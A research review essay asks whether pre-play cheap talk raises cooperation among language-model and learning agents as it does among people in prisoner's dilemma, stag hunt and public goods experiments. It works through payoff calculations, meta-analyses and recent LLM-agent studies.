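# Does cheap talk raise cooperation among AI agents as it does among people?

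## What cheap talk is, and what it would mean for the human finding to transfer

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version below, they earn points, and each cell lists the row player's points first. *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) used these payoffs in a laboratory experiment with people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the same payoffs for people playing against a chatbot, with each point worth eight pence.

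| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Player defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 37 points and cooperating earns 30. If the partner defects, defecting earns 17 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. Two players who reason this way end up with 17 points each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

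Now suppose the players can talk first, and one says that she will cooperate and expects the other to do the same. If the listener thinks she will keep her word with probability p, cooperating earns him 30p points on average, and defecting earns him 37p + 17(1 − p), or 17 + 20p. Defecting therefore earns him 17 − 10p more points on average. This advantage shrinks from 17 points when he is sure she will break her word to 7 when he is sure she will keep it, so even a promise he believes completely gives him no reason to cooperate.

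*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether a listener should believe a statement of intent. The statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives her a reason to carry it out. The promise to cooperate fails the first test because a player who means to defect also wants her partner to cooperate, which raises her payoff from 17 points to 37. It fails the second because a player whose partner believes her still earns more by defecting.

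All of this assumes that players care only about their own points. People in laboratory experiments depart from this assumption, cooperating far more in a social dilemma when they can talk first. Farrell and Rabin note in a footnote that, at moderate stakes, people seem to play the prisoner's dilemma as if they got a psychological payoff from cooperating with someone who cooperates. If so, the table above doesn't quite describe the game people are playing, and we can't assume that AI agents are playing the human version.

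### Cheap talk and babbling

Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and leave the payoffs unchanged. Farrell and Rabin add that the listener cannot verify them. A promise backed by a contract, or by a deposit that the speaker loses if she breaks her word, is therefore not cheap talk. This matters for AI agents because a programmer can easily make a message binding. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), for example, gave its agents a verifiable and binding channel as well as a cheap talk channel, and only the results from the cheap talk channel bear on the human finding.

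Talk is "cheap" when sending a message has no direct effect on what either side earns. It can still affect earnings indirectly if the listener acts on it, which is why it can carry information even between selfish players. The classic analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who would like an employer to think her somewhat abler than she is. An exact claim cannot be credible, because she would inflate it, and if the employer discounted every claim by a fixed amount, she would inflate it by that much more. But a rough claim can be credible if the employer distinguishes only a few broad bands of ability, because claiming the next band up may get her a job she cannot handle, and she does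 better to name her own. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more information their messages can convey.

Every cheap talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker chooses her words without regard to what she knows or intends, and the listener ignores them. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. Babbling qualifies because the listener can learn nothing from the speaker's words, and she can't influence him by changing them. In some games every equilibrium is uninformative. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* give the example of a speaker who wants the same action from the listener whatever the truth is. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has that form, since every speaker wants her partner to cooperate.

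Where interests do overlap, Farrell and Rabin find babbling implausible among people who share a language. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They may not believe what they hear, but they will understand it. Farrell and Rabin call this the rich-language assumption. It is reasonable for two undergraduates in a laboratory but plainly false for two algorithms that have never exchanged a symbol.

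### Other games, and playing more than once

The stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that a player has nothing to gain by defecting on a partner who cooperates. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter should therefore hunt stag only when more than seven-eighths sure that the partner will too. The game is not strictly a social dilemma, because the obstacle to cooperation is strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what the other side will do even when the rules and payoffs are known.

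A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Bin Tareaf (2026) uses a typical version in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Four players start with 20 points each, and every point a player puts into the common pool gives each of the four 0.4 points. The group therefore receives 1.6 points for each point contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 points, but a player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends with 44.

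In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock, such as a fishery, instead of giving to one. Each player keeps what it takes, but the depletion affects them all. In many versions the stock regrows between rounds, so taking less now lets the players take more later.

Players may meet once, in a one-shot game, or again and again, in a repeated game. Repetition can turn cooperation into an equilibrium. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma above another round follows with probability δ, the continuation probability, and that both players follow a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for good. A player who breaks the pattern gains 37 − 30 = 7 points at once. In every later round she earns 17 instead of 30, a loss of 13, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

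13δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, which is the same as δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

Anwar and Georgalos set δ at 0.8, well above the threshold. Four further rounds then follow on average, so a player who defects gains 7 points but loses an average of 52 in later rounds. The threat behind the rule is credible because defecting is the best reply once both sides expect defection. If selfish players knew the number of rounds in advance and reasoned it through, they would not cooperate. Both would defect in the last round, where defection can no longer be punished, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

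Constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so talk can affect which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose δ = 0.8 and each player chooses only between grim trigger and defecting throughout. Over the expected length of the game, two grim-trigger players earn 150 points each and two constant defectors earn 85 each. When the strategies meet, the defector earns 105 and the grim-trigger player 68. These totals are ranked as in a stag hunt. Grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is more than about 27% likely (17/62) to choose it too. Unlike in a single-round game, a message can therefore change the rational choice by raising a doubtful player's estimate above that threshold.

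Theorists disagree about whether a selfish player should believe such a message. A player who always defects also does better with a trusting partner, earning 105 points instead of 85, so the proposal to cooperate is self-committing but not self-signalling. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such messages are not credible in the stag hunt and that talk should achieve nothing there. Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force but still suspect that talk would help a good deal. They offer no proof, so the question remains one for experiments.

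### The artificial agents

Experimenters have let three kinds of machine talk. One is the learning agent, which acquires its behaviour from reward by trial and error and starts with no language. Its messages are arbitrary symbols that gain meaning only if sending or heeding them has been rewarded. Babbling is therefore a natural starting point for such agents. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) starts its algorithm with a fully babbling strategy in some runs and a fully revealing one in others, then lets reward shape what follows. Learning is harder when both parties are learning. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent can correctly treat the other party as part of a stable environment only while that party does not change. A partner that is also learning changes all the time, so a symbol that once signalled cooperation may stop doing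 so.

An algorithm with programmed speech gets its language from its designers. The main example is S#, an algorithm for repeated games introduced in *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018). S# computes a set of strategies from a description of the game, each with its own stock phrases. It keeps the strategies that offer a payoff it rates as achievable, narrows them to those that fit the partner's latest proposal, then picks one and sends its phrases. With its messages switched off, S# is identical to an older algorithm, S++, so comparing the two isolates the effect of talk unusually well. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* objects that the designers programmed both the speech acts and their effect on behaviour. This objection seems right, so S# can show what talk achieves once messages are tied to behaviour, but not that the tie would form without a designer.

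A language-model agent is a large language model that receives the situation as text and writes both its messages and its choices. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, show each model the payoffs without the name of the game, let it write one sentence to its partner, reveal both sentences and then ask for a choice. Their models are small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and they deliberately left out reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The chatbot in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2, is a reasoning model. This difference could matter a great deal, because a model that works through the payoffs at length may well arrive at the dominance argument given above, whereas one that answers at once may rely on what people in its training text usually do after a promise. *Corrupted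 by Reasoning* (2025) compares the two kinds of model directly in a public goods game.

### Four things that "it transfers" can mean

The communication effect is the cooperation rate with talk minus the rate without it, all else equal. The weakest claim is that the human finding transfers in direction, meaning that this effect is positive for AI agents as it is for people.

The claim that cheap talk has a similar-sized effect on people and agents is stronger and harder to test. If cheap talk raises cooperation from 40% to 80% among people and from 90% to 95% among agents, the effects are 40 points and 5, but the agents could have gained at most 10. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. When two players each cooperate in 70% of rounds, independently of each other, both cooperate in only 49% of them, so an effect on the cooperation rate can't be compared directly with an effect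 on joint cooperation.

The moderators of a finding, the conditions that strengthen or weaken it, can also transfer. These include group size, the continuation probability, and whether the parties talk once or before every round. An agent might show the same size of effect as people do at δ = 0.8, but show that same effect at δ = 0.1, where the calculation above rules out cooperation between selfish players. A study that tested only δ = 0.8 would miss this difference.

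The most demanding claim is that talk raises cooperation among AI agents for the same reason it does among people. A person may keep a promise because she dislikes letting down someone who relies on it. A language model may keep one because its own sentence, "I will cooperate", is in the text it generates its choice from, which makes a matching choice more likely. Both would give the same cooperation rate. Lorè and colleagues therefore argue that cheap-talk theory and human experiments don't settle what to expect of such agents, since a message may carry intent or may simply make the next action less random. The models may also be recalling the classic experiments, which were presumably in their training data. Bin Tareaf tests for this by changing the payoffs until the published human result is no longer the profitable one, then checking whether the agents follow the payoffs or repeat the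 published result.

How closely the AI result must match the human one depends on the purpose. Someone who runs a fleet of agents and wants fewer conflicts needs only the direction of the effect to match in their own setting. A social scientist who wants to replace human participants with models also needs the size of the effect and its moderators to match. Knowing the cause of the effect helps most in predicting what will happen in a setting nobody has tried.

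Each of these claims also depends on who is talking to whom. When two agents talk to each other, any rise in cooperation has to come from the agents, but when a person talks to an agent, the whole rise may come from the person, and the agent may cooperate just as often without the chat. Anwar and Georgalos note that talk between a person and a machine should work if the machine's stated intentions are informative about its later behaviour and the person finds them credible. Credibility is a matter of human psychology and depends on what people know about their partner. Anwar and Georgalos told their participants that they were chatting with a language model, whereas Crandall and colleagues concealed whether the partner was a person or S#.

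## How much talk raises cooperation among people, and why

Researchers have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more in social dilemmas when they can talk. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 estimates of this effect and found an average of d = 1.01.

The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. It lets researchers combine experiments that measure cooperation in different units. Suppose people in a public goods game contribute 8 points on average without talk and 14 with it, and the standard deviation is 6 points. Then d = (14 − 8)/6 = 1. If contributions follow a bell curve, about 84% of the people who talked contribute more than the average person who did not.

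For a choice between cooperating and defecting, the standard way to convert the effect size d to a change in the log odds is to multiply it by π/√3, or about 1.81. A d of 1.01 therefore multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 6.2. If 40% of people cooperate without talk, about 81% would cooperate with it, a rise of 41 points. *The sources of the communication gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) gives a similar average rise of 40 points, taken from Balliet's review and an older one by the economist David Sally.

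*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviews 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments to find what consistently changed people's choices. A model of pure self-interest usually failed to fit the results. For example, it got the direction of the effect of monetary stakes wrong and could not explain why the wording of the instructions mattered. It failed worst on language, which encourages cooperation far more than the model predicts.

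In the largest review, *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) compared 2,340 estimates of cooperation from 229,528 participants to see how nine features of a dilemma affect behaviour. Communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments for what players do) raised cooperation most. Studies that allow talk may differ from other studies in other ways, so Jin and colleagues also analysed 909 effects from experiments that varied a feature within the same study. These effects largely confirmed the pattern.

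In the regression table of the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, the coefficient for communication is 0.866 on the log-odds scale (95% confidence interval 0.585 to 1.147). Taken alone, that multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 2.4. The coefficient for sanctions is 0.310 when partners change between rounds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The 2.4 for communication is well below the 6.2 implied by Balliet's average, but the two are hard to compare because the regression compares results across different studies.

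The size of the effect also depends on how sharply the players' interests conflict. Jin and colleagues measure this with the K index, which for a prisoner's dilemma is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. If each player gets 30 for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, and the highest and lowest payoffs are 37 and 0, the index is 13/37, or about 0.35. A higher index means less conflict, and each rise of 0.1 lowers the estimated coefficient for communication by about 0.07, so talk raises cooperation more when interests conflict more. A test of AI agents in a dilemma with a high index should therefore show a smaller effect, even if the agents behave exactly as people do.

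Publication bias could inflate all these averages, since experiments in which talk had no effect may not have been published. Jin and colleagues found little sign of bias, but in their supplement they tested whether small studies report unusual levels of cooperation, which doesn't directly show whether studies with small communication effects went unpublished.

### Written talk

Most language-model agents can only exchange text, and Balliet found that written messages raise cooperation much less (d = 0.46) than face-to-face discussion does (d = 1.21). Written messages would raise a cooperation rate of 40% to about 61%, while face-to-face discussion would raise it to about 86%. The overall human average is therefore the wrong benchmark for two agents exchanging text. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, so the effect for two people should on average be smaller than for a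 group.

The gap between speech and text may have narrowed since then. In *Facebook-to-Facebook*, Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2015) had American students play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. The students then moved into new groups, talked for ten minutes, and played ten more rounds together. Some groups talked around a table, some in a Facebook group that showed names and profile pictures, and some in an anonymous text chat. The students said much more face to face, but both kinds of written talk raised cooperation as much as talking in person did.

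Abatayo and colleagues think that young adults have learned to communicate as effectively online as in person. They recruited only students with Facebook accounts, so the result may not hold for people less used to typing. The form of the exchange may matter too. In a 1996 experiment they describe, online talk did much worse than talk around a table, apparently because people wrote messages over one another instead of reading and replying. Others have found that people cooperate more after free conversation than after choosing from a fixed set of messages. Some experiments with AI agents allow only one sentence from each side, which is weaker than a free written conversation, and writing is already weaker than talking in person.

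### Talk before and during a repeated game

Written chat can still have a very large effect. Dvorak and Fehrler found this in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with 458 participants at the University of Konstanz. Each participant played seven games, each with a new partner, and after every round there was a 0.8 probability of another. Some pairs could not communicate, some chatted freely for two minutes before the first round, and some did this and also chatted for 40 seconds before each later round.

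The experiment added noise to the game. After both players chose, the computer turned each choice into a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. A player's earnings depended on her own choice and the signal of her partner's choice. If she cooperated, she earned 30 points when the signal showed cooperation and 0 when it showed defection. If she defected, she earned 37 and 17 respectively. On average, two players who both cooperated earned 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 points each, and two who both defected earned 19 each. When only one defected, she earned 35 on average and her partner earned 3.

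Noise makes cooperation riskier. The continuation probability needed to sustain it rises from 0.35 to (35 − 27)/(35 − 19) = 0.5, which is still below 0.8. A player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection should now pick grim trigger only if she thinks her partner is more than 40% likely to pick it too, compared with 27% without noise. The 40% threshold assumes she can see what her partner chose. If she sees only signals, it rises to about 76%. A player who has heard nothing from her partner may well doubt that her partner is that likely to pick grim trigger.

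Dvorak and Fehrler also varied what players learned after each round. Under perfect monitoring, they saw both players' choices as well as the signals. Under public monitoring, they saw both signals but not the partner's choice. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about the partner. The 2018 working-paper version gives these results, in percentage points:

| Monitoring | Gain from chat before the first round, all games | The same gain in the last three games | Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds, chat before the first round only | Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds, chat before every round |
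|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 53 | 66 | 10 | 0 |
| Public | 39 | 44 | 31 | 8 |
| Private | 44 | 54 | 35 | under 1 |

Most of the gain from the opening chat was already present in the first round. In the last three games under perfect monitoring, 38% of players without chat cooperated in that round, compared with 98% of those who had chatted. This would be expected if talk reduces strategic uncertainty.

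Under all three kinds of monitoring, chatting before every round raised cooperation more than an opening chat alone. The extra gain was largest under public monitoring, at 17 points. Under perfect monitoring, pairs who had only the opening chat caught up by the last game. Dvorak and Fehrler conclude in the published article that one conversation is enough when players can see each other's choices, but that repeated conversation is important when they cannot.

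The noise explains why. Even if both players cooperate, at least one of the two signals wrongly shows a defection in 19% of rounds (1 − 0.9²). A player who sees only signals can't tell an error from a betrayal, and the players may not have agreed in an opening chat on how to respond to a bad signal. Under private monitoring, players who had cooperated and then received a bad signal cooperated again 43% of the time without chat, 59% after an opening chat and 73% when they could chat every round. Many also told their partners truthfully which signal they had received. Players who had defected and received a bad signal returned to cooperation 4% of the time without chat, 7% after an opening chat and 37% with repeated chat.

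Balliet, by contrast, found no reliable difference between talk before a repeated dilemma and talk during it, as Anwar and Georgalos point out. The two results are compatible if later talk mainly repairs misunderstandings, because it would then help little in an experiment where few arise. Agents that see each other's moves exactly, as they do in many computer simulations, would also gain little from talking every round, but that would not be evidence of a difference between agents and people.

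### Separating the causes

In a repeated game a selfish player may have good reason to cooperate, so the Konstanz experiment can't show why talk also works when people meet only once. He and his colleagues studied that case with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma at the University of Amsterdam. If both players cooperated, each got 8 euros, and if both defected, each got 4. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the other got nothing.

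They compared three explanations. Meeting someone may reduce social distance, making it harder to exploit a person one has seen. Talk may allow type recognition, in which people judge whether a partner is likely to cooperate and act on that judgement. And talk lets people make promises, which commit anyone who dislikes breaking her word. Four treatments added these possibilities one at a time:

| Treatment | What happened before the choice | Cooperation rate | Joint cooperation | Average belief, after the meeting, that the partner cooperates |
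|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; the pair met in silence for 10 seconds afterwards | 21% | 4% | 34% |
| Silent | The pair met in silence for 10 seconds | 24% | 8% | 37% |
| Restricted | The pair talked for two minutes without making promises | 43% | 22% | 55% |
| Unrestricted | The pair talked freely for two minutes | 77% | 68% | 70% |

Baseline and Silent differ only in whether the meeting came before or after the choice. People in both treatments knew they would meet their partner face to face, so concern for reputation should have been about the same. Cooperation rates differed by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. He et al. conclude that reduced social distance did not matter here, and suggest that earlier experiments that found an effect had really measured concern for reputation.

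The Restricted treatment banned any statement that could turn out to be a lie, whatever the speaker intended. Players therefore could not say "I promise to choose X", but they could discuss the game, fairness or themselves. Cooperation was 19 points higher than in the Silent treatment. Since nobody had made a promise, He and colleagues attribute this rise to type recognition. Small talk alone might have had a smaller effect, since conversation about unrelated topics raised cooperation only from 27% to 35% in a 1977 experiment they cite.

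Lifting the ban on promises raised cooperation by another 34 percentage points. Of the 74 people in the Unrestricted treatment, 61 made a promise, as judged by at least two of four independent coders, and 54 of them kept it. Only 3 of the 13 who made no promise cooperated.

The 34 points are about 60% of the total effect of 56 points, but commitment may not account for all of them, because a promise can work in two ways. It may bind the person who makes it, and it may also persuade the listener that she will cooperate. Many people are conditional cooperators, willing to cooperate if they think their partner will, so a believable promise can change the listener's choice even if he doesn't feel bound by anything he said himself.

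To separate these two effects, He and colleagues had each participant rate, from 0 to 100, how likely their partner was to cooperate. They used the three treatments without promises to work out how often people cooperated at each level of belief. They then applied those rates to the beliefs of everyone in the Unrestricted treatment and estimated that these people would have cooperated 62.4% of the time if promises had no binding force.

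The actual rate was 77%, and they attribute the difference of 14.6 points, or 26% of the 56-point effect, to commitment. They attribute the remaining 41.4 points, or 74%, to type recognition.

### What the 74% includes

This estimate counts every change in belief as type recognition. Suppose two strangers agree that they should both cooperate, and each then thinks the other is more likely to do so. Neither has learned anything about the other's character, but the method would still attribute any resulting cooperation to type recognition. Economists would more naturally call this coordination through shared expectations. It would be safer to say that 74% of the effect worked through beliefs about the partner.

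Talk probably raised cooperation partly by helping people tell cooperators from defectors. In the Unrestricted treatment, people who faced a cooperator rated the chance of cooperation 37 points higher on average than people who faced a defector. The difference was 16 points in the Restricted treatment, with weaker statistical support, and in the two silent treatments people did no better than guessing. But the average rating also rose from 34% in the Baseline to 70% in the Unrestricted treatment, so people became more optimistic as well as more accurate.

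Nearly half of the 41.4 points that He and colleagues credit to type recognition appeared only when people could make promises. Cooperation reached only 43% in the Restricted treatment, where they could not, and rose to 62.4% when they could. An agent that could judge its partner's character but gave no weight to promises would miss this increase.

The label "commitment" is also broad, covering anything that makes people more willing to cooperate at a given level of belief, such as sympathy for the partner or a sense that the conversation has established a norm.

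The calculation also assumes that beliefs cause choices. People who had already decided to defect may have reported a low opinion of their partner to justify that decision. In the treatments with a meeting beforehand, participants gave the relevant rating after making their choice. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that beliefs predicted what the partner actually did, which would not happen if people had only matched their stated beliefs to their own choices.

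This reply is weaker than it looks for the Unrestricted treatment, where partners tended to make the same choice (a correlation of 0.47). Someone who chose to cooperate and then said her partner would too would often have been right. The reply is stronger for the Restricted treatment, where the correlation was only 0.15, but so few pairs took part that the evidence for accurate beliefs is weak. He and colleagues also cite a study of trust games suggesting that the problem is small.

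Another assumption is that, without promises, people with the same beliefs cooperate equally often in every treatment. The overall curves for the three treatments look alike. But participants whom a separate test had classed as selfish responded less to their beliefs in the Baseline than after a meeting, which suggests that meeting the partner changed something besides their beliefs. The division into 74% and 26% is at best approximate, because the Unrestricted treatment had only 37 pairs.

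The result also comes from face-to-face talk. Text could still convey some of what people learned in person. The partner's gender and looks had no detectable effect on beliefs, but beliefs were about 34 points higher in pairs where both people made promises than in other pairs. In the Restricted treatment, however, people picked up something about their partners that the researchers could not identify. If it was tone of voice or facial expression, text would remove it. People may also feel less bound by a promise typed to a stranger than by one made in person.

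In a repeated game, confidence in the partner can lead even a selfish player to cooperate, so more of talk's effect may also come from changing players' beliefs about their partners. There is no reason to expect the 74% figure to hold for typed chat before a repeated game, whether the players are people or machines.

The human experiments leave four channels to look for in artificial agents:

- shared expectations, when talk gives each side a better idea of what the other will do;
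- promises, when people keep their word although breaking it would pay;
- norms, when discussion leads a group to agree on how its members should behave;
- judging the partner, when people use a conversation to decide whom to cooperate with.

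## Coordination: talk that tells each side what to expect

A message can raise cooperation just by changing what the listener expects the speaker to do. Neither side has to care about the other or feel bound by what was said, so this channel requires less psychology than any other. It does require a game in which a player's best choice depends on the partner's choice, such as a stag hunt or a repeated game. In the repeated game at Konstanz, for example, most of the gain from an opening chat was already present in the first round, when the players had only the chat to tell them what to expect.

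### Aumann's stag hunt

The stag hunt that Farrell and Rabin discuss is Aumann's. These are its payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Player hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 9p on average and hunting rabbits earns 7 + p, so hunting stag earns more only when p is above seven-eighths.

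Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because both players earn more. Hunting rabbits is safer for a player who is unsure of her partner, which makes the rabbit equilibrium risk-dominant. Charness notes in *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* that the theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used Aumann's game to illustrate the conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance.

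Whether a player plans to hunt stag or rabbits, she wants her partner to hunt stag. A player who hunts rabbits earns 8 instead of 7 if her partner hunts stag. If the players can talk, both kinds of player therefore have a reason to say "stag". If both say it, the listener learns nothing, which is why Aumann expected talk to achieve nothing in this game.

Suppose half of all partners intend to hunt stag and always say so. If every rabbit hunter also says "stag", the listener's estimate that a partner will hunt stag stays at 50%. If a fraction λ of the rabbit hunters admit their plan, a listener who hears "stag" should raise the estimate to 1/(2 − λ). The message is worth acting on only when this estimate reaches 7/8, which requires λ to be at least 6/7. About 86% of the rabbit hunters would therefore have to admit their plan, against their own interest.

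The economist Joseph Farrell took the opposite view. As Lo (2007) explains in *Language and Coordination Games*, Farrell held that a listener should believe any self-committing statement about what the speaker plans to do, whereas Aumann held that the statement must also be self-signalling. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because a speaker who is believed earns 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting rabbits. A speaker has a reason to lie only if she has already settled on rabbits, perhaps because she doesn't expect to be believed.

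So the dispute depends partly on whether the speaker decides what to do before or after she talks. If she talks first, she can still choose the action that suits a listener who believes her, but if she has already committed to rabbits, she can only use her message to try to get 8 instead of 7.

### What people do in stag hunts

Charness tested Aumann's conjecture with one-way messages, in which only one of the two players speaks. When the sender chose a message before an action, pairs coordinated on the efficient outcome much more often than people who could not communicate. The message lost much of its credibility when the listener knew that the sender had already chosen an action. The results therefore fit Farrell's view better when the message came first, as it ordinarily does, and Aumann's better when the action came first, which is the situation his argument describes.

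Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared coordination games with different payoffs. Without messages, play converged on the worse equilibrium, as it had in earlier experiments. Messages moved play towards the better one, but less so when players had a strict preference about what the other side chose, as they do in Aumann's game. They read this as support for Aumann. In the 2001 published version, they add that informative communication does not necessarily lead to the better equilibrium. For example, a message that raises a player's confidence that the other will hunt the stag from 50% to 80% is informative, but with Aumann's payoffs she should still hunt rabbits, because 80% is below the threshold.

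Together, the two experiments suggest that people trust messages more than Aumann's argument implies they should, but that the incentive he identified makes messages less effective.

### One word among four agents

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four language-model agents played a stag hunt over three rounds. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone hunted rabbits, the stag hunters earned nothing and the rabbit hunters earned 3 each. In one condition, each agent broadcast a single non-binding word before the four chose.

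Some groups contained four different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Others contained two pairs, each from the same model family. In the groups of four different models, no agent hunted stag without talk, but with talk 96.7% of choices were stag. In the groups made of pairs, talk raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%.

Another version of the paper gives 48.3% for the mixed groups with talk, which other authors have quoted, but this seems to be half of the true rate. The same version lists 50.0% for the same-family pairs, yet it reports that these agents earned 30 points each over three rounds, which is possible only if all four hunted stag every time.

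The agents quickly settled on an obvious signal, the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", but these worked less well, Madmoun and Lahlou suggest, because they did not name the action. Agreeing on meaning this quickly depends on a shared language, as one would expect from Farrell and Rabin's rich-language assumption.

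An effect of nearly 97 percentage points is larger than any in the human experiments described so far, but this game was unusually easy for cheap talk. A rabbit hunter earned 3 points whatever the others did, so she had nothing to gain by luring them after the stag. Aumann's objection therefore doesn't apply, and four agents that all announce "stag" have good reason to believe one another. The threshold was also lower. Hunting stag earns at least as much on average as hunting rabbit if there is at least a 30% chance that all three others hunt stag, which requires each of them to be about 67% likely to do so if they choose independently.

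The prompts differed in more than the chance to talk. Before choosing a word, the agents that could talk read that their goal was to send a message that would help them coordinate with the others. The silent agents' prompt didn't give them a goal like this, but asked them to consider the risk of coordination failure. Some of the gain may therefore come from being told to coordinate. Giving the silent agents the same instruction would better isolate the effect of talk.

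Madmoun and Lahlou also tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model o1-preview, in a public goods game with punishment. Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 100% with them. This doesn't show that talk can overcome a conflict of interest, because the game's rules removed the conflict. The experimenters multiplied the common pool by 4 and divided it among four players, so a player who contributed a point got it back and gave each of the others a point too. Surprisingly, the agents without messages still contributed nothing, but the agents with messages could switch to contributing without giving up any points.

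### When the message is bad news

If talk works by informing the listener, it should sometimes lower cooperation. For example, a hunter who learns that her partner is going after rabbits should go after rabbits too.

This may be what happened in *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of GPT-4o agents played several two-player games, including a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew its partner's description. Some pairs exchanged messages in English, some exchanged lists of ten numbers with no agreed meaning, some exchanged nothing, and some saw random numbers produced by a computer. A version of the paper released in October 2026 adds Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

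In this experiment's stag hunt, two stag hunters earn 4 points each and two rabbit hunters earn 2 each. If the two players choose differently, the rabbit hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter earns nothing. A rabbit hunter therefore gains a point if she can persuade her partner to hunt stag, which is the feature that worried Aumann. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to hunt stag too.

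Exchanging messages in English lowered the cooperation rate from 52% to 35% in single-round stag hunts between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent. Buscemi and colleagues print exchanges that suggest a reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative agent proposed mutual cooperation, and its selfish partner replied that both should defect, then defected. The selfish agent didn't try to mislead its partner, though it stood to gain by doing so. If selfish agents are as candid in the stag hunt, a cooperative partner that reads their messages has reason to give up on the stag.

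Unlike the silent agents, the agents that could talk were told to stay in character, so the fall may not be due to the messages alone. DeepSeek-V3's mixed pairs hunted stag 37% of the time when they exchanged English messages and 88% of the time across all the other conditions. Some of those other conditions had the same instruction but allowed only numbers, and cooperation in them stayed above 81%. For this model, at least, the instruction can't account for the fall by itself. But the English condition also told the agents to be convincing and to treat the scenario as real, which may have mattered.

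The numerical messages show that a signal can affect behaviour without telling the listener what to expect. GPT-4o agents mostly repeated numbers from the payoff table. In 18 of 50 mixed pairs playing the stag hunt, the cooperative agent sent a row of 4s, the reward for hunting stag together, and the selfish agent answered with 3s, the reward for hunting rabbits while the partner hunts stag. The cooperative agent then hunted stag in nine of these pairs and rabbits in the other nine, so its partner could not have predicted its choice from the row of 4s.

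Buscemi and colleagues also tested whether listeners' choices depended on the most common number in the message they received, running a separate test for each combination of model, game and pairing. In single-round games, they found a significant link in 21 of the 60 combinations they could test when agents had been told to communicate, and in 23 of 57 when agents had only been asked to write random numbers. When the numbers came from a random number generator, they found no significant link in any of 53 combinations. Listeners can evidently react to patterns that the sender never meant as a signal.

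### Talk in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

The January version of *When Numbers Start Talking* concludes that communication has a weaker effect in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, and links this to cheap-talk theory. The October version repeats the claim for GPT-4o. The numbers give the claim little support, so it is weak evidence that agents behave as the theory predicts.

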